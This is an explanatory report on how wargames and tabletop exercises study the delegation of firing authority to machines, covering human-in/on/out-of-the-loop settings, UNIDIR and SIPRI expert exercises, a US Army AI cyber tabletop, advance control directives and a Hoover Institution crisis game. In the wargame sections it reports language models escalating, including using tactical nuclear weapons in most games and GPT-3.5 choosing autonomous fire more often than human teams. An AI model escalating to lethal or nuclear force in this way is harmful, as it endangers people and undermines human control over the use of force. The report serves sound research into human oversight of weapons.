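# How wargame players delegate firing decisions to machines under time pressure

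## What is engagement authority, and how can a wargame player change it?

Engagement authority is the permission to decide that a weapon will fire on a particular target. Delegation means transferring that authority from a person to a machine. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. Former Pentagon advisers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and the Navy's ship-mounted Close-In Weapon System in the 1980s, and that both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

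Real crises in which a commander had to decide how much to delegate are rare and hard to study, so some researchers use games. In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face consequences set by opponents, umpires or a script. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, often with no live opponent. Only a handful of either kind deal with delegation, and their results differ. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, reports that players used autonomy settings to signal resolve, while every group in one 2025 session of a Stanford University game required a person to approve each firing throughout.

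### One ship and a fast boat

In a hypothetical example, a warship in a narrow strait has a gun that its own radar and computer can aim. A small boat turns towards the ship at 40 knots, covering a nautical mile every 90 seconds. The radar flags the boat at two nautical miles, and the gun has to fire before it comes within half a mile, which leaves 135 seconds.

With a human in the loop, the machine may propose the boat as a target, but a person must approve each firing. An officer looks at the radar track, tries the radio, checks a camera and says yes or no. If that takes 30 seconds, the crew has plenty of time for one boat. Ten boats coming at once would outpace the crew by their number as much as by their speed, because the officer needs 300 seconds and has 135, enough to judge four boats and start on the fifth.

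With a human on the loop, the machine selects and fires on the boats without asking for approval each time, while the officer watches and can stop it. The important interval is now the time between the machine marking a target and firing. If ten firings are spread evenly over the same 135 seconds, the officer has about 13 seconds per boat to notice that one is a fishing vessel and press the stop button. The machine can keep up, but the officer has less than half the time for each judgement.

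When the human is out of the loop, the machine selects a target and fires, and no one can intervene in time. The machine may take a second or two to decide, and the officer spends no time on the decision.

A ship's gun can end up out of the loop without anyone having chosen that setting. If the gap before firing shrinks to two seconds, or the supervisor's screen goes dead, a gun that the crew calls "on the loop" is effectively out of it. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that the three labels are not agreed legal classes, and that the real degree of control depends on the system's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene before an engagement. Human control can be just as weak in a system labelled "in the loop". Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, relays testimony about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated target lists in Gaza, that human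 checks took as little as 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male. If the account is accurate, people held engagement authority but hardly used it, though the account comes from six unnamed intelligence officers and remains largely unverified.

Who holds engagement authority also depends on what counts as "a particular target". In July 2026 a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, Russian operators steered the drone towards the station, and its software then selected the specific object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. By the definition used here, the machine held engagement authority because it selected the object, even though people had launched the drone and chosen the place.

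Horowitz and Kahn distinguish software that only recommends targets from weapons, because people still decide whether to pass a recommended target to the weapon's operator. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), doubt that this distinction will last. They argue that software that assigns targets and determines when to strike is already selecting and engaging them, whatever hardware does the shooting. On the imaginary ship, that would put engagement authority in the combat computer rather than the gun, so a player who changes "the gun's" setting should know which of the two it controls.

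### Four choices that look alike

The captain can decide about the gun at several moments, and reports on games do not always keep them apart.

The night before entering the strait, the captain might order that the gun may fire by itself if more than three boats approach within two miles at over 30 knots. This is predelegation, in which a commander gives a subordinate or a machine authority in advance, to use if stated conditions arise. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom force may be used, can include such conditions. At that point the captain has time to think and can get legal advice, but has to guess what the boats will look like.

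The captain can also loosen authority during the crisis, once the boats are on the radar, by moving the gun from in the loop to on the loop. This gives the gun the same freedom as the order given the night before, but the captain now knows more about the attack and has far less time to use that knowledge.

The captain may also consider the switch and leave it alone. Declining to loosen looks the same in a log as nothing happening, so it is easy to miss or overcount. A team has declined only if it had the looser option, knew about it, and considered using it.

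Taking control back means returning engagement authority to a person after someone has delegated it to a machine. This is possible only while the crew can still reach the machine.

Suppose two captains finish the day with a human in the loop. One refused to delegate from the start. The other let the gun fire by itself for ten minutes, disliked what it did and took control back. A study that records only final settings would score them the same and miss what the second captain's reversal shows about delegation.

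### How a game puts the choice to its players

In some games, the team picks from a fixed menu of written options, perhaps "approve each shot", "fire unless stopped" or "fire freely". Every team answers the same question, so an analyst can count the answers and compare teams. However, the designer has already done part of the players' thinking. Players who want the gun to fire freely at boats but not at aircraft cannot say so unless the menu includes that option. The menu also introduces the subject to players who would never have raised it themselves.

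In other games, autonomy is a setting that players may change each turn. The analyst can then see when a team changed it, in which direction and after what event, so this format is the best for detecting a team that delegates and later changes its mind. But offering the choice every turn also encourages players to change the setting.

In an open discussion, a facilitator describes the boats and asks what the group would do, without giving players a list of options. An analyst can learn whether engagement authority comes up unprompted, what conditions people attach to it and which arguments persuade others. Answers are hard to count because a group may drift towards a view without anyone committing to it, and one confident speaker's view can be mistaken for a consensus.

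| | Fixed menu, offered once | Setting open each turn | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting authority in advance | Yes, if offered before the crisis | Yes, on the first turn | Yes, as a stated intention |
| Loosening in a crisis | Only if offered during the crisis | Yes, with its timing | As a stated intention |
| Declining to loosen | Yes | Yes, though inattention looks the same | Only if someone raises it |
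| Taking control back | No | Yes | As a stated intention |

It is not known whether the format changes what human players choose about firing authority, and no game appears to have tested this by running one scenario in two formats. The nearest hint comes from games played by language models. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security affairs, describes a game in which models ran two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis in two versions of the game, but used nuclear weapons in a third, in which one side had the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. In an earlier experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. Payne's models chose actions from a menu and had specified goals, whereas the models in the first two versions of the later game could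 move freely and set their own agendas. The article acknowledges that it is unclear which difference mattered, and each version was run only a few times.

### A real clock and a described one

Time pressure in a wargame can apply to the players or only to the scenario. The players may have 135 seconds on a wall clock, after which the boats arrive whether or not the team has decided. Alternatively, the briefing may say that the boats will arrive in 135 seconds, but the team spends twenty minutes deciding what it would do.

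The second kind is easier to run and may account for most of the time pressure in games about delegation. It is good evidence of whether people think a crew could cope with the speed, and what they would be willing to authorise if it could not. Somebody drafting rules of engagement at a desk reasons in much the same way about hypothetical boats. But it cannot show what people do when they have almost no time to act. Under a real clock, players might delegate because they are overwhelmed, or they might freeze and leave the gun as it was, which an analyst could easily mistake for a considered refusal to delegate.

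The comparison would not be hard to design. Rautenbach describes experimental wargames that simplify the rules so that researchers can vary one thing at a time and run dozens or even hundreds more playthroughs than a traditional game allows. Such a game could vary only the clock. No game on delegation appears to have done this, so anyone reporting that players delegated "under time pressure" should note which kind they faced.

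### What human play can and cannot show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to draw out human judgement where there is little real-world data. They write that wargames are valuable for showing how and why players decide, as well as what they decide, particularly when a game runs only once or twice, so they treat the discussion after the game as essential. On the ship, one good session might reveal that officers trusted the machine to recognise a boat but not a surrender.

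One good session cannot show how often real commanders would do the same. Suppose five teams play and none of them delegates. Even if 45 percent of all such teams would delegate, that result would occur about one time in twenty, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly half. If none of twenty teams delegated, the upper limit would fall to about 14 percent. Both limits assume that the teams are a random sample of real commanders, which people who turn up to play a game are not.

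The field is far from producing such numbers, according to the War on the Rocks article. Most of the self-described analytic wargames its writers had reviewed did not adequately quantify statistical significance, account for bias or run enough control baselines. The article doesn't list the games, so this is an informed impression rather than a survey. For the ship, a control baseline would be a set of similar teams who face one boat instead of ten. Without it, nobody can say that the swarm caused the delegation, because the teams might have freed the gun against one boat too. The article adds that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. If this is right, a team's choice to leave the switch alone is somewhat more informative than a choice to flip it.

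Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, but that doesn't solve the problem of small samples for this question, because repeated runs of one model precisely measure that model's habits rather than people's. Panda and Reddie argue that models playing wargames yield data about models, and they suspect that the models escalate partly because the strategic writing in their training data dwells on threats and coercion. The reply in War on the Rocks disputes that explanation and defends machine decision-making as a fit subject for wargames, but it concedes that games played only by models tell us much more about the models than about how people would fight.

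### US policy: Directive 3000.09

A player in the role of an American captain is portraying someone under orders. The main policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. As quoted by CSIS, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The imaginary gun meets that definition whether the human is on the loop or out of it.

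Meeting the test does not make a weapon illegal. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the 2023 text came out, told reporters that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) lists some of these requirements: people who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. So the captain could free the gun without breaking the policy if the weapon met the directive's requirements and the rules of engagement allowed it. It is less certain how much judgement counts as "appropriate", because the phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*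 (2026).

The text did not change in 2025, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the latest update. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. On 27 September the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, in *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* (2026), reported that the new version was not yet public, and none appears to have come out by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version.

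Congress may settle part of this by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "human judgment" phrase into law and partly define it. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, the Arms Control Association reports. In effect, the bill would require the Pentagon to buy weapons from which a crew can take back control. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

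Military doctrine seems to be moving the other way. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that envisions a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, because the guidance describes the future and the official was describing the present. The designer of a game set in the 2030s therefore has to decide which policy the captain is under and tell the players.

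## What limits do participants set before a conflict begins?

US policy does not specify which boats the captain in the strait may let the gun fire on by itself, or for how long, so someone has to write those limits into orders beforehand. Two research institutes have asked experts what limits they would want on autonomous weapons, and the US Army has held a similar discussion about software that defends computer networks. All three organizations used tabletop exercises without a live opponent, so the results show what people say they would allow.

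### The UNIDIR exercises

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran six regional exercises between September 2020 and June 2021. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports that 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries took part. Governments nominated some and UNIDIR invited the rest. The United States, Russia and India each had at least one expert among them, but China and Israel had none.

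UNIDIR compares the decision to use force to an iceberg. The visible tip is the execution of a mission, and the submerged part is the earlier decisions, such as setting rules of engagement, vetting targets and estimating harm to civilians. After a pilot session, UNIDIR limited the exercises to mission execution so that participants had more time for detail. Participants therefore discussed how much control they would want during an attack, but did not draft the orders that would require a commander to keep that control.

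The exercises divided an attack into five steps: find the target, fix and track it, make final checks on risk and law (the "target" step), engage, and assess the result. For each step, participants chose full direct control by an operator, a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or a human "off the loop" (UNIDIR's term for out of the loop). Engagement authority lies in the target and engage steps.

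Participants made these choices first in the abstract and then for four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in the kind of target (fixed or mobile, inhabited or uninhabited, at a known or unknown location) and in the level of risk (high or low) to civilians and to civilian or dual-use infrastructure.

The experts were most willing to let machines find and track targets. At the target step, when civilians were at high risk, legal experts leaned towards full direct control, while technical and military experts would also consider a human in the loop. All three groups accepted looser settings when the risk was low. In most scenarios, the experts chose the strictest settings for the engage step. The exception was a target at a known location with little or no risk to civilians, where they were split almost evenly across all four settings, from direct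 control by an operator to letting the weapon fire unsupervised.

The professions also interpreted the question differently. When UNIDIR asked for the "most suitable" setting, technical experts took this to mean what is feasible, military experts what is useful, and legal experts what is lawful. The lawyers' stricter answers may therefore reflect the law more than their own caution. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe tendencies without giving counts, because the scores were meant to start discussion rather than produce statistics.

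Some military experts valued autonomous weapons because they can keep working when the link to the operator fails. Others objected that a commander without a link cannot know what the weapon is doing or intervene. The legal experts would accept a human in or on the loop in some circumstances, but only if some communication with the weapon lasted throughout.

### Limits on targets, area and time

UNIDIR treated area and time as factors that might influence a choice, so its results do not show how far or for how long a weapon should operate alone. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked about these limits more directly in January 2024. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes a two-day exercise about two imaginary loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area until they recognise a target.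 Participants used a form to state what limits they would place on target types, area, duration and the weapon's effects, and whether they would require supervision and a way to deactivate it. The report thanks 22 experts by name. Most participants were lawyers who specialised in international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

The munitions were meant mainly for places where communications fail, so a human would have no control over them after launch.

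| Target | Conditions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | No civilians; up to two hours in the air | Most tolerated it |
| Pick-up trucks with mounted guns | Civilians possibly present | More than half would never allow attacks on objects that are military only through their use |
| Soldiers in trenches | No civilians seen; up to 20 minutes in the air | Evenly split |
| Civilians whose posture suggests they are about to fight | Up to 20 minutes in the air | All rejected it |

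The type of target seems to have mattered more than the time limit. Most participants would let a munition hunt tanks for two hours, but only half would let one hunt soldiers for 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because the two munitions also differed in how they recognised targets. Participants who accepted the anti-tank munition reasoned that a tank remains a lawful target throughout the flight, but a soldier may surrender or be wounded after launch.

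According to Bruun, many of the answers reflect a rule of thumb that if one thing about an attack is unpredictable, the others should be predictable enough to compensate. The three things that could vary were the target, the surroundings and the weapon's own software. Most participants found it at least problematic for more than one of these to be unpredictable. Those who would accept less supervision wanted tight limits on area and duration in exchange, but Bruun reports no agreed maximum for either.

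Participants disagreed about whether such limits could entirely replace supervision. Many held that control includes being able to cancel an attack until the last minute. Others thought constant supervision was desirable but not legally required, as long as users could still exercise judgement about the situation. In one version, machine learning raised the tank hunter's accuracy from 85 to 95 percent, but about half the participants ruled it out because users would understand the weapon less well. Almost everyone rejected a weapon that kept learning after launch.

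Most participants tolerated the original tank hunter, but many said that its 85 percent accuracy was too low in any context. Bruun does not report how many people held both views. If a substantial number did, their limits depended partly on which feature of the weapon they had just been asked about.

### The Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0

UNIDIR excluded autonomous cyber weapons from its exercises. The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 covered only cyber defence. Officials said it concerned securing the Army's own networks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The AI software might disconnect a computer or block an intruder, but nobody discussed letting it fire a weapon. The exercise is therefore evidence about delegation in general, but not about delegating the authority to fire.

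The half-day exercise took place at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to the US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Fourteen executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and CrowdStrike attended, alongside Army leaders and US Cyber Command officials. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent organisation, designed the scenario. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war, and an adversary is using AI to attack Army networks in repeated waves, adapting to each defence faster than people can respond.

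Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes an exercise in which each executive suggested how to handle a crisis and then took questions from officers and officials, with no simulated battle. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, afterwards asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said he had told his team to work out what a "risk acceptance continuum" would look like. Under such a policy, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) could take more actions on their own as the threat grew.

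The continuum was therefore a task for Eubank's staff, not a rule that participants had agreed on or tested. Much of the case for it came from the scenario, which assumed that human defenders could not keep up. The executives also had a commercial reason to agree, because the Army planned to buy some of the tools suggested at the exercise and test them in two units.

Since then, the Army has been more cautious in practice than the talk suggested. Eubank later said that the Army had not let any agents "assume risk on their own behalf", according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. In October he told a conference that all the agents' work still had a human in the loop. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Meanwhile, the Army was about to award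 contracts for agents that respond to intrusions autonomously, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). All of this is consistent with the continuum, which would keep agents under close control in peacetime. Whether the Army would loosen that control in a war remains untested.

### Advance control directives

Someone must still decide, before the attack, what each level of a continuum allows. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes doing this in a document called an advance control directive. It is a detailed form of predelegation in which the commander also accepts responsibility for what the machine does.

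Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes the idea from medicine, where a patient can write an advance care directive that tells doctors which treatments to withhold if the patient later becomes unable to decide. A commander facing a missile attack has a comparable problem, because careful thought takes longer than the attack. Under the proposal, the commander does that thinking beforehand.

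The commander works with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and decision scientists in a simulator. They slow down a fast engagement to examine each decision the machine would make, and vary the conditions to find out where it fails. They use the results to write a directive that sets the machine's permitted actions and the triggers for them. The directive also describes the machine, the conditions in which it may operate, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, the safety procedures, and who is responsible for what. During the operation, the machine acts within these terms and keeps a record, which the commander reviews afterwards to improve the next directive.

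Devitt argues that signing the form is not enough to make a commander responsible, because a commander who received partial or misleading information has not really made the decision, much as a badly informed patient has not really consented. If the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, Devitt claims, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. The directive does not in itself make delegation acceptable.

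Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent offers weak support for the idea. Advance care directives have helped in some cases, but there is considerable evidence that they often make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds. This makes the machine more predictable, but not the battle. A doctor may also notice that a patient's situation differs from the one the directive was written for, whereas a machine will carry on unless somebody foresaw the difference and wrote it into the conditions.

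### An example directive for a ship

Devitt mentions countermeasures against an incoming attack as one possible use. The directive below is an invented example for the warship in the strait, which now faces missiles as well as boats.

A missile flying at 600 knots covers a nautical mile every six seconds. If the radar detects it five miles away and the ship must fire before it comes within one mile, the crew has 24 seconds, too little time for an officer who needs 30 to approve a firing. The captain therefore signs an order the night before that puts the officer on the loop for this threat only, meaning the system can fire without approval but the officer can stop it.

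| Term | What the captain authorises |
|---|---|
| Area | Firing at targets within five nautical miles of the ship, while the ship is in the strait |
| Time limit | 02:00 to 06:00, with no automatic renewal |
| Target class | Objects flying below 500 feet at more than 400 knots and closing on the ship; never boats |
| Supervision | The system announces each target and waits five seconds, during which the officer can stop it |
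| Withdrawal by a person | The captain or the officer of the watch can end the authority at any time |
| Automatic withdrawal | The authority ends if the stop control or display fails for ten seconds, a friendly aircraft comes within 20 miles, or the system has fired at four targets |
| After withdrawal | A person must approve each firing until the captain signs a new order |
| Record | The system stores its radar tracks, warnings and firings for review |

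The height and speed limits are meant to exclude airliners, which fly much higher at such speeds, and helicopters, which are much slower. A friendly fighter could meet both limits, which is why there is also a condition about nearby aircraft.

The withdrawal terms are the hardest to write, because each is also a way to disarm the ship. An enemy who knew about the four-target limit could send four cheap decoys and then a real missile, which would arrive before the officer could approve a shot. Without the limit, a faulty radar could keep the system firing at nothing, or at a target it should not hit. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a military drone that loses its link waits for a set time, flies to a chosen area and then returns to base or lands. This case is simpler because the drone, unlike a ship under missile attack, has somewhere safe to go while it waits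 for instructions.

Adding boats to the target class would make the directive much harder to defend. A missile is military by nature, and very little else flies that low and fast towards a warship, whereas a small boat may be a fishing vessel, and its status depends on what the people aboard are doing. In a busy strait, both the target and the surroundings would be unpredictable, the kind of combination that most of SIPRI's participants found problematic. The earlier order, which let the gun fire whenever more than three fast boats approached, has this weakness.

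### Would people keep to these limits?

Participants in a discussion can set a strict limit, such as requiring a person to approve every firing, without risking the loss of a ship. UNIDIR's military experts said that armed forces have no incentive to deploy a weapon they do not understand or whose behaviour they cannot constrain. That is plausible in peacetime, but a losing force may decide that an unreliable weapon is better than none. UNIDIR's scenarios did not describe the enemy's capabilities or the participants' own side's forces, and some participants considered this information essential to the choice.

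UNIDIR and SIPRI also asked mainly about attacks that a force chooses to make. A commander who distrusts the tank hunter can leave it on the ground and attack later by other means, but the captain cannot delay responding to an incoming missile. The same experts might well have accepted more delegation for defending a ship, though neither exercise tested this.

Participants can also set limits that are too loose, since nobody at the table has to explain why a machine shot down a friendly aircraft. The Army's participants heard about a relentless attack but did not have to deal with an agent that cut off a headquarters by mistake. If that had happened during play, they might have been much less willing to let agents act alone.

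The choice of participants also matters. Bruun warns that a group made up mostly of lawyers will concentrate on legal concerns. A group of software executives overlooks different issues. Bruun also warns that discussing limits can make a weapon seem acceptable to people who would rather ban it.

Participants' views on which risks matter more are probably more reliable than the exact settings they chose. UNIDIR's and SIPRI's participants both wanted more control when civilians might be present, even though the scenarios and questions differed. A general tendency to sound cautious would make every answer stricter, but would not by itself explain why answers changed with the risk to civilians.

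An AI agent can play the opponent, so providing one need not be expensive. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a cyber exercise from July in which members of two US congressional committees played Washington and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. In a similar exercise, participants could write a directive for a ship and then defend the ship under it. No published exercise appears to have done this, so the size and direction of any gap between the limits participants state and how they play are unknown.

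## Do players hand over firing when attackers outpace the crew?

In a crisis game from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, American crews near Taiwan cannot keep up with the Chinese boats and aircraft around them as a confrontation worsens. Players must decide whether to let a new AI system take over the firing. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) appears to be the largest study of human players on this question, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The experts had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government. The published results do not include how many teams let the AI fire.

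### The confrontation near Taiwan

The scenario is set in 2026. The United States announces a package of missiles for Taiwan that would make an invasion harder, and China responds with exercises that look like a rehearsal for one. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts sail towards the Taiwan Strait. China's maritime militia, largely fishing boats that work for the state, manoeuvres dangerously close to the American ships. Chinese fighters fly overhead and repeatedly lock their missile systems onto ships and aircraft. When a US destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, militia crews fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra security personnel. Nobody is reported hurt, and the American commander decides not to shoot back.

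The players' briefing slides, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation*, then describe crews with too much to do, commanders who are struggling to interpret the rules of engagement, and manned defences that cannot respond quickly enough to the growing number of threats. The next slide introduces an AI system that links the defences of every ship in the group, distinguishes friend from foe and prioritises targets. It has passed its required tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The system can run with a human in the loop or fully autonomously. According to the slides, full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because it engages targets faster.

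The strike group's commander wants to use the system, and only the president can authorise that. Players take the roles of six senior officials, such as the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who have to send the president a recommendation. They are planning for the coming week, so they are deciding what the system may do in encounters that have not happened yet. The president has given them three priorities, in this order:

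1. Protect the lives of US service members.
2. Minimise damage to the strike group's ships.
3. Avoid escalating the crisis with China.

The faster defence serves the first two priorities, if it works. Caution serves the third, which the president ranks last. A team that followed the ranking literally could justify recommending full autonomy. But it could also argue that one wrongful shot might start a war that would kill far more Americans than the militia would, so restraint would serve the first priority too.

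The briefing at first makes the case for full autonomy look stronger than it is. Players learn that the existing manned defences are too slow, but nothing in the slides suggests that the new system would be too slow with a human in the loop. The officer in the strait had time to judge four of the ten boats and start on a fifth. "Combat effectiveness" may not translate directly into boats, but if it does, the promised 30 percent improvement would bring the total to just under six, which would help this crew but not save it. A team could sensibly let the AI pick out targets, keep a person in charge of firing and accept a modest loss of speed.

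The larger problem is that Lamparth and colleagues gave every team the same account of overworked crews. They varied what teams heard about the AI system and its operators, but not the pace of the threat. Without a comparison group of teams told that the crews were coping, even a complete count of the teams that chose full autonomy would not show that the speed of the attack led them to choose it.

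### The seven firing orders

After a discussion, each team writes down the outcome it wants from the crisis and selects its orders from a list of seven.

| Order | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the strike group with any suitable weapon | The mission commander |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | Not stated |
| Hold fire without the president's approval | The president |
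| Put automated defences on auto-fire | The AI, which also chooses the target |
| Put automated defences on manual firing control | A person, after the AI chooses the target |
| Human decides the target and the firing | A person |
| Hold fire at all costs | Nobody may fire |

Auto-fire is the only order that lets the machine fire without human approval. Manual firing control keeps a human in the loop to approve every shot. The list has no option for a human on the loop, who would supervise the machine and could intervene, and auto-fire comes with no stated power to do so. Some players may have chosen manual control only because supervised autonomy was not offered, and others may have chosen auto-fire on the assumption that somebody would be watching.

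Teams can select as many orders as they like, which makes individual answers hard to interpret. A team that chooses both auto-fire and "hold fire unless fired upon" may want the AI to shoot only after an attack, which would be predelegation with a clear condition. Or it may want the crews to hold back while the AI fires based on its own threat assessment. Combining auto-fire with "hold fire without approval from President" is odder, because waiting for the White House would remove the speed that makes auto-fire attractive. A team might also select all three settings for the defences, perhaps because it wants the anti-missile weapons to fire on their own and the guns to wait for an officer.

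Counting the teams that selected auto-fire would therefore combine those that let the machine fire freely with those that let it only return fire. An analyst would need each team's full set of orders to separate them and, ideally, a record of what its members thought they had agreed. The time pressure is also only described to the players.

### What the 48 teams chose

Before choosing, each team learned how accurate the AI system had been in testing and how well its crew had trained, both of which Lamparth and colleagues assigned at random. The system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in the low-accuracy condition and 95 to 99 percent in the high-accuracy condition. A crew with low training had taken a basic computer course, and only some of its members had practised on the system. A crew with high training knew the system well, and testers had evaluated the system under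 stress in conditions much like the crisis.

Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically significant effect on the human teams. An early version of the paper, based on 107 players in 21 teams, found signs of an effect from accuracy but had too little data to confirm it.

Random assignment across 48 teams is unusual in a field where most games are small and uncontrolled, as War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* notes. Even so, a study with 48 teams can miss a substantial effect. If the teams divided evenly, 24 heard the low accuracy figure and 24 the high one. Suppose 10 teams in the low group and 16 in the high group chose auto-fire. Any navy would care about that gap of 25 percentage points, but it would not be statistically significant on a standard test. If the true difference were that large, a study of this size would miss it more often than not.

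The predicted effect of training is less clear. Good training makes it safer to switch the system on, but it also makes it safer to leave the firing decision with the crew. These effects could cancel out, and the result would look the same as if players had ignored training.

Lamparth and colleagues do not report how many human teams chose auto-fire, how many chose to have the AI pick targets for a person to approve, or how many left both decisions to people. Auto-fire may therefore have been rare or common, which makes the study much less informative. They say the data are public, apart from private details about the players, so it should be possible to work out the counts, but nobody appears to have published them. The paper's main purpose was to compare people with the language models of 2023 and 2024, and one of those models, GPT-3.5, chose auto-fire more often than the human teams did.

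The paper also doesn't explain the players' choices, because it reproduces none of the human teams' discussions. One team could have selected manual firing control because it distrusted the AI, even if it agreed that the attackers had outpaced the crew, while another could have done so because it thought the crew could keep up.

### Why the aggressiveness score does not measure delegation

Lamparth and colleagues give an overall aggressiveness score for the human teams, but it cannot replace the missing counts because they class all three settings for the defences as aggressive, including the one in which a human decides both the target and the firing. To calculate the score, they subtract the number of de-escalatory actions a team selected from the number of aggressive ones and adjust for the number of actions.

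Suppose one team selects only full human control. This counts as one aggressive action and no de-escalatory ones, so the team scores plus one before the adjustment. A second team selects auto-fire, "hold fire unless fired upon" and "hold fire without approval from President". These count as one aggressive action and two de-escalatory ones, for a score of minus one. The second team scores as more peaceful even though it has let a machine decide when to fire. The adjustment would change the size of these scores but not their order.

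The paper acknowledges that the classification is subjective and uses the score only to compare groups of players. This is reasonable because every group faces the same classification. But it would be misleading to treat a high score as a sign that a team trusted the machine.

The same caution applies to a result about consistency between the game's two moves. Human teams that took aggressive actions in the first move had a 94 percent probability of doing so again in the second, compared with 65 percent for teams that took de-escalatory actions in the first. This suggests that teams have a fairly stable style of play. It doesn't show whether teams that delegated firing were more warlike, because teams that kept every firing decision human also count as aggressive in the first move. In the second move, the aggressive category covers 12 of the 14 options, including gathering foreign intelligence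 and preserving the status quo.

### How many mistakes 99 percent accuracy allows

Even at 99 percent accuracy, errors are a concern when a strike group surrounded by boats and aircraft needs many assessments. In the second move of the game, players learn of hundreds of incidents over three days, so 200 assessments is a modest assumption. Suppose that these assessments are independent.

At 99 percent accuracy, the expected number of errors in 200 is 2, and the chance of getting all 200 right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. At 95 percent accuracy, the expected number of errors is 10, and the chance of a perfect record is about one in 28,500. High accuracy in the game means anything from 95 to 99 percent, so teams in the same condition may have pictured systems whose error rates differed fivefold.

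Some of the system's errors would not lead to a wrongful shot. It might fail to recognise a real attack, which endangers the ship but harms no bystander. It might also misjudge a boat while under an order to hold fire, or in a way that does not change what it does next. The briefing gives a single accuracy figure and does not divide the errors into false alarms and missed attacks.

The share of errors that are false alarms depends partly on how many contacts are real threats. Suppose that 20 of the 200 contacts are real threats and 180 are harmless, and that the system is equally accurate with both.

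| Accuracy | Expected errors | Missed threats | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 6 | 54 | 79% |
| 85% | 30 | 3 | 27 | 61% |
| 95% | 10 | 1 | 9 | 32% |
| 99% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 8% |

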